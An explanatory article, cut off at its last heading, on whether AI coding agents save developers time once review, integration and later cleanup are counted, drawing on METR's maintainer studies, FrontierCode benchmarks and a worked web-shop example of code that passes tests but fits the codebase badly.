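# Whether AI-written code saves developers time once review, integration and refactoring are counted

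## From an AI suggestion to a merged change, and how to count the time

AI coding tools, which developers often call assistants, write or change source code on request using a large language model, a system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites figures in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI every day in 2026. The tools usually produce code within seconds or minutes, and most of it runs.

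Whether AI-written code saves time is harder to establish. A company needs code that works inside an existing codebase, which is all of an application's source code, tests and build files. Other people wrote most of that code, and other people will have to change it. The codebase has shared components, naming habits and a structure, and the team has never written down some of its rules. Fit is how well a change uses and follows all of these, beyond doing what someone asked for. Checking a change for fit and reworking one that lacks it both take time, often for someone other than the person who asked the tool for the code.

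### The path of a change

Most changes start as a task in a team's shared list. A task is a short written request to fix a fault or add a feature. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download invoices as PDF files. A developer takes the task and creates a branch, a separate working copy of the codebase, so that her unfinished work does not disturb colleagues. She produces a draft, with or without AI, and saves it in small labelled steps called commits. She then reads it through, runs it and downloads an invoice or two to check the totals.

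Next, the code goes through automated checks. Tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Style checkers, called linters, scan the code for bad formatting and known bad habits without running it. Both take little machine time and almost no human attention, but they catch only problems that someone has written a test or rule for. If the shop's code already has a function that prints prices and the new draft adds a second one, every test may still pass.

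The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that shows each added and deleted line alongside a description of its purpose. In code review, someone other than the author reads the pull request, asks questions, requests corrections and eventually approves it. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software developer Osmani (2026) writes that review catches bugs and spreads knowledge of the system through the team. A maintainer, who is responsible for the project's code, then merges the change, or accepts it into the codebase. Later, the team packages the merged changes into a release that customers can use.

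The change then stays in the product, often for years, and continues to take up developers' time. Colleagues read it when they work on nearby code, fix its bugs, and sometimes refactor it, restructuring the code without changing what it does. If a tax rule changes and the shop has two functions for printing prices, somebody has to know about both. Duplication like this is an example of what programmers call technical debt, a shortcut that makes later changes slower or riskier.

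### From completions to whole pull requests

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces how the tools moved along this path in about four years. In June 2022 GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, launched Copilot, which suggested the next few lines while a developer typed. In September 2023 Copilot and a rival editor, Cursor, added a chat window inside the editing program. From early 2025 several products worked as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, reading files, editing them and running tests, while the developer watches and approves. In May 2025 GitHub added an agent that accepts a task from the list as a human colleague would, works on a remote machine and returns a draft pull request. Supervised and independent agents have since become harder to tell apart, because products such as Claude Code and Codex can work either way.

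Each step enlarged the piece of code that a person has to judge at once, from a line to an edit across several files to a finished proposal. Each step also shifted more of the writing to AI. At the mid-sized software company that He and colleagues followed from January 2024 to April 2026, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. Osmani points out that code review used to keep pace without anyone planning it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code far faster than people can read it. Measurements made with the completions of 2022 are therefore weak evidence of whether the agents of 2026 save or lose developers time.

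### Net time saved

Net time saved is the time a task takes by hand minus all the time people spend on it when they use AI, including checking, repair, review and later cleaning up. The author's own part is the easiest to write down. Let H be the time by hand. With AI, the author spends P minutes writing the request and waiting, then R minutes reading and checking the draft. With probability q the draft is usable as it stands. Otherwise the author repairs it, which takes F minutes on average. The author's expected time with AI is

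P + R + (1 − q)F

and the author saves time whenever this sum is smaller than H.

In an invented example, the invoice task takes 90 minutes by hand. With AI, requesting the draft and waiting for it take 10 minutes, and reading it takes 25. Half of all drafts are usable, and the rest each take 50 minutes to repair. The average is 10 + 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 60 minutes, so the author saves 30. A task takes 35 minutes if the draft is usable and 85 if it needs repair.

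The count also includes other people's time. Suppose that a reviewer needs 15 minutes for the change when a colleague wrote it by hand, but 30 minutes when an AI did, because nobody can explain why the code looks the way it does. The extra 15 minutes cancel half of the author's gain. Some months later, another colleague finds the second price-printing function and spends 20 minutes removing it, which would not have been necessary with the hand-written version. The team has now lost 5 minutes overall, although the author remembers the change as a success.

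| Whose time (invented minutes) | By hand | With AI | Team's running balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| Reviewer | 15 | 30 | +15 |
| Colleague, months later | 0 | 20 | −5 |

With these numbers, the author saves time even if every draft needs repair, since 10 + 25 + 50 is only 85 minutes. But if the extra 35 minutes of review and cleanup stay the same, the team needs at least 60% of drafts to be usable to break even. An author and a manager can therefore both reason correctly and disagree about whether the tool saves time.

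Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 programmers work with Copilot and then label each segment of their own session recordings with what they had been doing. The tool's usage log recorded only when suggestions appeared and when programmers accepted or rejected them. It missed the thought that went into wording requests and the checking that programmers put off until after they had accepted the code. Counting these activities nearly doubled the estimated time programmers spent dealing with suggestions.

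A year later, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, gave a formula for the time a single suggestion takes. It adds the time to check the suggestion, the time to edit it if the programmer accepts it and the time to write the code by hand if the programmer rejects it, with the last two weighted by their probabilities. A suggestion is worth showing only if this total, plus any wait, is less than the time to write the code unaided. The break-even acceptance rate is therefore checking time plus waiting time, divided by writing time minus editing time. If a line takes 20 seconds to write and 5 to check, with no waiting or editing, the programmer has to accept one suggestion in four to break even.

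The same calculation applies to larger pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from professional tasks in 44 occupations, reports that an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts worked, and graders preferred its version 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the speedup falls from 90 times to 1.12 times.

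Assuming a full redo, which sets F equal to H in the formula above, is harsh because many poor drafts need only a repair. *GDPval* also counts every attempt that graders ranked below the expert's as a failure, although the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing attempts was that they were acceptable but weaker. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) keeps the benchmark's times but lets the time spent fixing a failed draft range from zero to a full redo, which gives a speedup between 1.12 and 3.56. Even a model that never erred would not exceed 3.56, because the expert still has to read its work. In the invoice example, the same limit is 90/35, or about 2.6. Better models raise q and lower F, but past a certain point the author can get much faster only by reading more quickly or having a good reason to read less.

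That makes R the awkward term, because the author chooses it. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use the same model to prepare a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst looks faster but has only passed the two wrong figures to someone else. Lijo calls this moved time, because the time shifts from writing to reading, from now to later, or from one person to another. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, where finding a flaw takes five minutes on average, a worker who thinks the tool makes a tenth as many errors as it does looks about 12 minutes faster per task than a worker who knows the true rate. Once the time someone spends dealing with the extra flaws is counted, the same worker is 33.5 minutes slower.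 These figures come from a model and not from people at work, but the direction of the result does not depend on the particular numbers.

The word "usable" raises a similar problem. An author who accepts any draft that passes its tests will report a higher q than a maintainer who also checks the same drafts for duplicated functions and ignored conventions, because code can pass every test and still fit badly. A tool may therefore look better partly because the definition is laxer, while reviewers or colleagues spend the extra time later.

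Some flaws get past everyone, so Lijo suggests reporting a break-even repair time instead of a single verdict. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra flaws in every hundred tasks, it saves time overall as long as a flaw takes less than 600 minutes to fix, since 18 divided by 0.03 is 600. A team that builds an internal dashboard and a team that handles payments can reasonably draw different conclusions from that number.

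The price of the tool is best counted separately, in money. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about $13 per developer per active day for typical use of Claude Code, but notes that heavy use of independent agents can cost as much as the labour or more. The paper adds that most productivity studies leave out the effort of prompting, evaluating and integrating AI code, as well as the cost of maintaining it. It proposes a cost model to fill this gap, but the model has not yet been tested on project data.

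### Why more output need not mean time saved

Companies seldom measure any of these terms. They count what their systems already record, usually lines of code or merged pull requests.

Lines of code are the weaker of the two measures. The duplicate price function adds lines and so counts as output, while the colleague who removes it gets a negative count. An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) worked at an organisation whose AI-written code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month. Nobody there could say what the extra lines were worth. The interviewee used the number as a signal to investigate when it jumped.

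Pull requests are closer to finished work, but they vary in size, and a developer can split one into three. They are also still some steps away from a released product. Demirer and colleagues, using data on more than 100,000 developers, estimate that supervised agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so the measured gain depends heavily on which stage is counted.

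A count of pull requests also doesn't include the hours spent on them. The company in the study by He and colleagues set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer, and it came close in April 2026. Extra working days account for up to a fifth of the rise, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. He and colleagues treat the count only as a proxy for productivity. Scientific American describes a report on more than 500 developers by the analytics company Multitudes, in which engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests and showed signs of working longer hours. A team that merges more pull requests while working longer hours may be doing well, but it has not saved time.

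Another approach is to estimate how long the finished work would have taken by hand. Epoch AI, a research group, had three language models estimate this for each merged pull request in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. By these estimates, on 8% of the days a core contributor was active in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

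Besides being noisy, that hypothetical counts hours that nobody would have spent. When tasks become quicker, people do some that they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues for this reason that time saved on the new mix of tasks overstates the gain in value. In a sample of eight pull requests by one METR staff member, three and a half were work that the person would not have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the hours that all eight were estimated to take by hand.

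Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, propose replacing the amount of generated code as a metric with indicators such as defect density, maintainability and lead time. Lead time is the time elapsed from the first commit to the merged change, which is useful to know but does not measure labour.

### Working time and elapsed time

When developers wrote every line themselves, the time they spent working on a change was roughly the same as the time that elapsed, apart from the wait for a reviewer. With agents, the two can differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three tasks each need 5 minutes of prompting, 40 minutes of an agent's work and 25 minutes of reading. Done one after another, they take 210 minutes. If the developer instead prompts three agents in a row, she finishes prompting after 15 minutes, the first draft is ready after 45, and she finishes reading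 the third after 120. Elapsed time falls from 210 minutes to 120, but her working time is 90 minutes either way, most of it spent reading.

P in the formula therefore includes the wait if the author sits and watches, but only the prompting if she does other useful work in the meantime. Running more agents reduces the waiting but not the time needed to read each draft, and it adds more drafts to read. Osmani describes one solo developer who runs 20 to 30 agents at once and has largely stopped reviewing their code. He puts his effort into detailed plans and automated checks that code must pass before it merges. He isn't responsible for a large team or a decade-old system.

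METR (2026) estimated working time from 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff held in January 2026. It counted a ten-minute window as work, once only, if the person typed at least one message in it, however many agents were running. Compared with a language model's estimates of how long the recorded tasks would have taken by hand, this gave time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times. The person with the highest figure also ran the most agents at once. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds, partly because the records contain only tasks for which people had already chosen to use the tool, and partly because the estimates of time by hand tended to be too high.

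### Three ways to study the question

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly decide whether a developer may use AI on a given task, and compare average times with and without AI. In a before-and-after comparison of firms that adopted AI at different times, they measure how each firm's output changed after adoption and subtract the change over the same months at firms whose use stayed the same. In a survey, they ask developers how much time they think AI saves them.

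Random assignment strengthens a trial because it keeps developers from reserving AI for the easy tasks, but it can't correct for tasks that are never entered. In a trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, developers described each task before it was randomly decided whether they could use AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Others recorded their time unreliably because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. A trial also gives an average effect but little information about single tasks, because each task is done only once, with or without AI. Lijo calculated that the data from METR's earlier trial are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

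Comparisons across adoption dates can cover far more people. The analytics company Jellyfish supplied records of 100,000 engineers at 500 companies for a study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. He and colleagues applied the method to individual developers inside one company, where the early adopters had been opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using the tools. A plain comparison of users with non-users would have counted that head start as an effect of AI, so the study compares each developer with the same developer's earlier months. Even so, the developers chose when to start, and something else may have changed for them at the same time. The outcome in such comparisons is also nearly always a count of output, which has its own weaknesses.

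Surveys are cheap and quick, but they are poor evidence of how much time AI saves. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. Surveys are more useful for learning what people did and why. For example, METR learned by asking that 30% to 50% of the developers in its later trial had been holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

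## Code that passes its tests and code that fits the application

A change is correct if it makes the program do what the task described without breaking anything it did before. A developer who joins from another company may write correct code from her first week, but her colleagues will still ask her to redo parts of it because it does not fit the application.

A team's expectations of a code change fall into five levels. Behaviour is what the program does when it runs, including whether it is correct. Interfaces and shared components are the functions the codebase already provides for common jobs and the agreed ways to call them. Local conventions are the team's habits for naming, layout and where each kind of code goes. Architecture is how the codebase is divided into parts and which parts may use which. Unwritten intent consists of product decisions that people have made but not recorded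 in the code or the task. Whether a change fits the application depends on the last four levels.

### Discount codes in a web shop

Suppose the shop from the invoice example asks an agent to let customers enter a discount code at checkout. The agent reads the checkout code, then writes the feature and a dozen tests, all of which pass. A customer with a valid code pays less, and a customer with an expired code sees an error message. The feature behaves as the task described.

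The shop has a helper function for money, which rounds the discounted price of each item to the cent before adding the items up. The agent's code takes the discount off the total and rounds once at the end. On a €100 order with 10% off, which is what the agent's tests use, both methods give €90. On three mugs at €9.95 with 15% off, the helper gives €25.38 and the agent's code gives €25.37. The invoice still uses the helper, so it is now a cent higher than what the customer paid. A test would catch this only if it used a price where the two methods round differently. A style checker would miss it because the multiplication breaks no rule, but a reviewer who knows about the helper would catch it.

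The shop also keeps all its checks on customer input in one file. The agent copied the gift-card number check from that file into the checkout code and changed a few names. The copy works, so the tests pass. Some style checkers look for duplicated code and might flag it, although the changed names make that less likely. A reviewer may well miss it too, because a pull request shows the added lines but not the older lines they resemble.

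All database access in the shop is supposed to go through one layer of functions, which also records in an audit log who changed which order and when. The agent's code queries the database directly, so the discount is saved and the price is right, but the log has no entry. The discount tests pass because they check prices. A standard style checker does not flag the direct query, although a team can write a rule that fails any file that loads the database library from outside the layer. Without such a rule, the shop depends on a reviewer who knows why the layer exists. If the reviewer misses the fault, an accountant may find it when somebody disputes an order.

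Finally, the agent's code lets customers use several discount codes on one order. The company had decided against this a year earlier, after some customers combined codes and bought goods below cost. It made the decision in a meeting, and nobody wrote it down where the agent could read it. The agent may also have added a test that two codes give two discounts, in which case the test would fail if someone corrected the mistake. A reviewer would object only if she had heard about the decision, but the product's owner, who decides what the shop should do, would object as soon as he or she saw it.

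| Fault | Level | Test | Style checker | Reviewer | Product's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds the total instead of each item | Shared components | Only with an awkward price | No | If she knows the helper | Unlikely |
| Copies the validation | Local conventions | No | Sometimes, with a duplicate detector | If she remembers the original | No |
| Goes around the audit layer | Architecture | Only if it reads the log | With a custom rule | If she knows the layer | Only when someone needs the log |
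| Lets discounts stack | Unwritten intent | No | No | If she heard of the decision | Yes |

The entries in this table can change. If someone adds "one code per order" to the task, stacking becomes a behavioural fault that a single test will catch from then on. The rule about the database library does the same for the audit layer. Teams differ a lot in how many such rules they have written down, so the same agent can produce changes that fit well at one company and badly at another.

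### METR's check of 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, is an early measurement of the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge. METR wanted to know why agents did well on benchmarks while developers in its first trial worked more slowly with AI. It took 18 tasks from two of the open-source codebases in that trial: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of 100,000 lines. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted each task without seeing the tests the human author had written for it.

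The agent's code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and looked for five kinds of failure. They judged that all 15 attempts needed further work before a maintainer could merge them.

| Failure | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
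| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting, style-checker or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Failures outside the core function were about as common in the attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed them. Only four attempts passed, which is a very small sample, but it doesn't suggest that code that works also fits the application.

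One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, but it didn't use the library's existing function for counting such characters, as the human author's version did. It was also longer and included input type checks that the library didn't need. METR estimated that the repair, including tests and documentation, would take 15 minutes.

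The attempts that passed their tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the 78 minutes the tasks took by hand. The author therefore still saves time if requesting and reading the draft take less than 52 minutes together. The repair estimates are rough, though, and METR staff rather than the people who maintain the code made them, by comparing each attempt with the human solution. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards, and METR used a simple agent that it had spent only a few hours adjusting.

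### Maintainers judge the patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues in their own projects. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation generator Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (reported faults or requests) from open-source Python projects, whose automated grader runs tests on each attempted solution. Five models wrote the pull requests, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

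METR sent the maintainers only code that had passed the automated grader and counted everything else as rejected. To check that assumption, it also gave them a small set of patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid solution for only one of those issues.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted a change or requested revisions, and gave a reason. METR also included 47 of the human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that rate as the ceiling and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

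Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores for the models averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's (standard error 2.7). Roughly half of the pull requests that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The gap also appeared in each project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so the study cannot show whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that maintainer's.

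METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some changes passed the tests without solving the problem, some solved it but broke other code, and others worked but were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The 24 points therefore include incorrect code that the tests missed as well as working code that did not fit the project.

As newer models came out, the typical rejected change moved from code that did not work towards working code that did not fit the application. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had faults in the core function. Claude Opus 4 had a similar merge rate to 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic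 models.

METR also expressed the gap in task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had even odds of success on issues that take a person about 50 minutes when the automated grader judged its work, but on issues of about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both numbers are unstable because most issues in the benchmark are short, but the difference between them is large.

The study's limits bias its results in different directions. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the first review. METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the quality problems, and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, and they were judging old issues. However, METR's instruction to ignore missing tests, the most common failure in the 2025 check, favoured the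 models.

The study also leaves unclear whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the grader, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old.

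### Testing the models of 2026 for fit

Newer benchmarks are meant to measure what the maintainers were judging. The most detailed is from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks from 36 open-source codebases. The codebases' maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. They split the criteria into blockers, which would make them refuse to merge a change, and lesser points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The average score is therefore no higher than the share of solutions a maintainer would merge, and usually lower.

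The grading combines several methods because no single one can assess every level of fit. Tests check the behaviour, and the project's own build and style checks run as usual. Another check limits which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. A language model then reviews the code's conventions and design, using criteria the maintainer wrote. The agent's own tests must also fail on the unrepaired code, since a test that passes both before and after a change does not show whether the change worked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examined agents' fixes for slow code, found that the tests in 17 of 28 merged fixes also passed on the code before the fix.

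In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to route every warning in a C++ program through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so solutions that did this scored zero.

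In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had reported 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra on the 100 hardest tasks of a revised version, 1.1. The versions differ, so the rise is only a rough measure of progress, but it is large for three months. In October Cognition replaced the benchmark again. The reference solutions in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) change 67% more files than those in version 1.1, in codebases 25% larger, and the criteria for correctness and design are stricter.

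| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta) | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Fewer than eight points separated these models on version 1.1. On the larger tasks, the two leaders lost about ten points, while the others lost between 19 and 26. Models that score similarly on small changes can differ widely on larger ones, so a team should be wary of choosing a tool by its results on small tasks.

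Cognition sells a coding agent and keeps the benchmark's tasks private so that models can't learn them, which makes its results hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's benchmark review, *FrontierCode 1.1*, lists the benchmark as having too little information for a verdict. Cognition's own model came last of the six on the new version, which counts slightly in the company's favour.

Other benchmarks measure specific aspects of how well code fits an application. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns maintainers' review comments into constraints that a program can check, and pairs them with 303 repair tasks from 75 codebases. Many repairs that passed the functional tests broke these constraints. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) has a language model give each change a separate score for how well it fits the codebase, where zero means a problem serious enough to block the merge.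 *SWE Atlas* (2026), which has agents write missing tests, records whether they reuse existing helper functions but doesn't count this in the final score.

Open-source developers discuss their decisions in public, so less of the intent behind their code is unwritten than in a company's private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on the harder case of private code, using ten tasks from codebases licensed from companies. The tasks include getting billing right, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best performer, Claude Fable 5.1 working in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Ten tasks are too few to rank models with confidence, and the figure comes from the benchmark's maker.

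Epoch AI applied a similar standard to work beyond programming. In a test that Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks from the organization's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and staff graded the results by the criteria they use for colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report the October results in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had handed it in.

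Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two models in the title, which top Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

These results are weak evidence of how well the models write code, because in October they did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement or a feel for a pattern in examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many samples of the house style for graphics, much like an agent that reads a codebase and then doesn't follow its conventions. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because the criteria a model meets may be the easy ones. But models can meet the standard on some tasks. Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making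 task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and now partly automates that step.

### How much of fit is taste

A maintainer may reject a change simply because she would have written it differently. Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, raises this objection to the March study in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). He points out that the maintainers rarely rejected a change for breaking other code, and regards their complaints about quality as largely a matter of opinion.

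The study's results partly support this. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human solutions, even though their own projects had merged all of them. But on average they rated the human solutions as 90% of the way to a mergeable change, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

Outside experiments, a merge is an even noisier signal. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most in whether a change was merged, for both people and agents. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes by agents and attributed the unmerged ones to workflow and timing as well as to failing tests and incomplete work. Maintainers also accept code that breaks their own rules. In *Quality and Security Signals in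 AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), they merged 73.5% of the agents' changes, including many that added new style-checker warnings. Merged code may also fail to do its job. *Merged, Not Measured* found that 9 of 30 merged performance fixes brought no significant gain or made things slower.

Maintainers' arbitrary preferences cannot explain the whole gap in the March study, however. Overly strict maintainers would have been equally strict about the human solutions, and dividing by the 68% acceptance rate for those solutions would have removed the effect. About half of the models' passing changes still fell short after that adjustment.

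A better objection is that the study compares finished work with first drafts. Human solutions in these projects have usually been reviewed and revised before anyone merges them, while each model's change was a first attempt. Some of the 24 points may therefore reflect the lack of a second attempt. The study is a poor guide to what a developer and an agent can produce together over several rounds, though it fairly represents what happens if a developer submits an agent's first draft unread.

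Test results can be unreliable too. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned and so reject correct code, while others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

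A convention matters for developer time to the extent that breaking it makes work for somebody later. Bracket placement makes almost no work, because a formatting program can fix it in a second. The copied validation makes none until the rules for gift cards change. The skipped audit log may make days of work. A reviewer who treats all of these as equally serious wastes the author's time on brackets, while one who dismisses them all as taste leaves the audit log for someone else to fix. Even conventions that are pure habit save some time, because colleagues find code faster when it is where they expect it.

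Conventions might matter less if agents also did the maintenance, because an agent can read and remember more code than a person. METR raised this possibility in 2025 but thought it somewhat unlikely, because conventions help any project grow. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) offers some evidence for METR's view. It gave agents a series of tasks in the same codebase, so they had to build partly on their own earlier code. They often rewrote functions that already existed, including ones they had written a few tasks before. The codebase became messier with each task, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

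## Why assistants miss the surrounding context

A language model finishes training before it is used on a particular application. A company could train a model on its own codebase, but Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, point out that the next commit would make such a model out of date. An agent must therefore learn about the application from text it receives while working. When its change does not fit the application, the agent may not have received the necessary text, or may have received it and not followed it.

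### What an agent reads before it writes

The text begins with the request, which in the shop is one sentence asking the agent to let customers enter a discount code at checkout. The agent's software usually adds an instruction file, a plain-text document of the team's standing rules for agents. Two common names for it are AGENTS.md, a format that many tools share, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code loads at the start of a session. Claude Code does not load AGENTS.md by default, as McMillan (2026) notes in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, so a team can write rules in a file that its agent never opens.

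From there the agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model reads the longer text before it writes the next command. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's Codex and notes that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents share it. The agent lists folders, searches, opens a few files, edits them and runs the tests. If no command outputs the code of the shop's money helper, the model writes its rounding code without the helper in its text.

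Agents search code in two main ways. Text search, often with a program called grep, finds every line that contains an exact string. Semantic search looks for similar meaning. A program splits the codebase into pieces beforehand and turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then returns the pieces closest to a question. A text search for "discount" would not find a helper named add_prices, but a semantic search for "round a price to the cent" probably would.

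An agent can't read a large codebase all at once because a model takes in only a limited amount of text, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Filling the window with loosely related code can also make answers worse, which programmers call context rot. *RepoReasoner* (2026) asked models to predict a program's output, giving them 10,000 and then 30,000 tokens of code. With more code, one small model improved from 36.0% to 40.3%, while a sibling specialised for code fell from 40.4% to 37.8%.

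On long tasks, the text outgrows the model's context window, and the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) collects users' reports that agents then stop following standing instructions, revive approaches the user had rejected and redo finished work. These are anecdotes, but any summary leaves things out, and a summary of a summary leaves out more. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids summarising summaries by always working from the original text. This cut costs by up to half without lowering scores on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, but those scores do not measure whether the summaries kept a team's rules.

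### Four places where a rule gets lost

The faults in the shop's discount feature could each have a different cause.

| Cause | Example in the shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the rule down | One discount code per order | Add it to the task or the instruction file |
| The agent did not find it | The money helper | Better search, or a pointer in the instruction file |
| Common habits outweighed it | The audit layer | An automatic check that fails when code breaks the rule |
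| Nothing rewarded following it | The copied validation | Training and benchmarks that score fit as well as behaviour |

An agent may read about the shop's audit layer and still write a direct database query, because direct queries appear in many programs and the audit layer in only one, which makes the query the more likely output. The copied validation passes the same tests as a call to the shared function would, so training or selecting a model by test results doesn't reward it for reusing code.

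A direct query looks the same whether the agent missed the rule or ignored it, so the finished code doesn't show which happened. Telling the two apart requires an experiment that compares the agent's code with and without the rule supplied.

### Finding what somebody has already written

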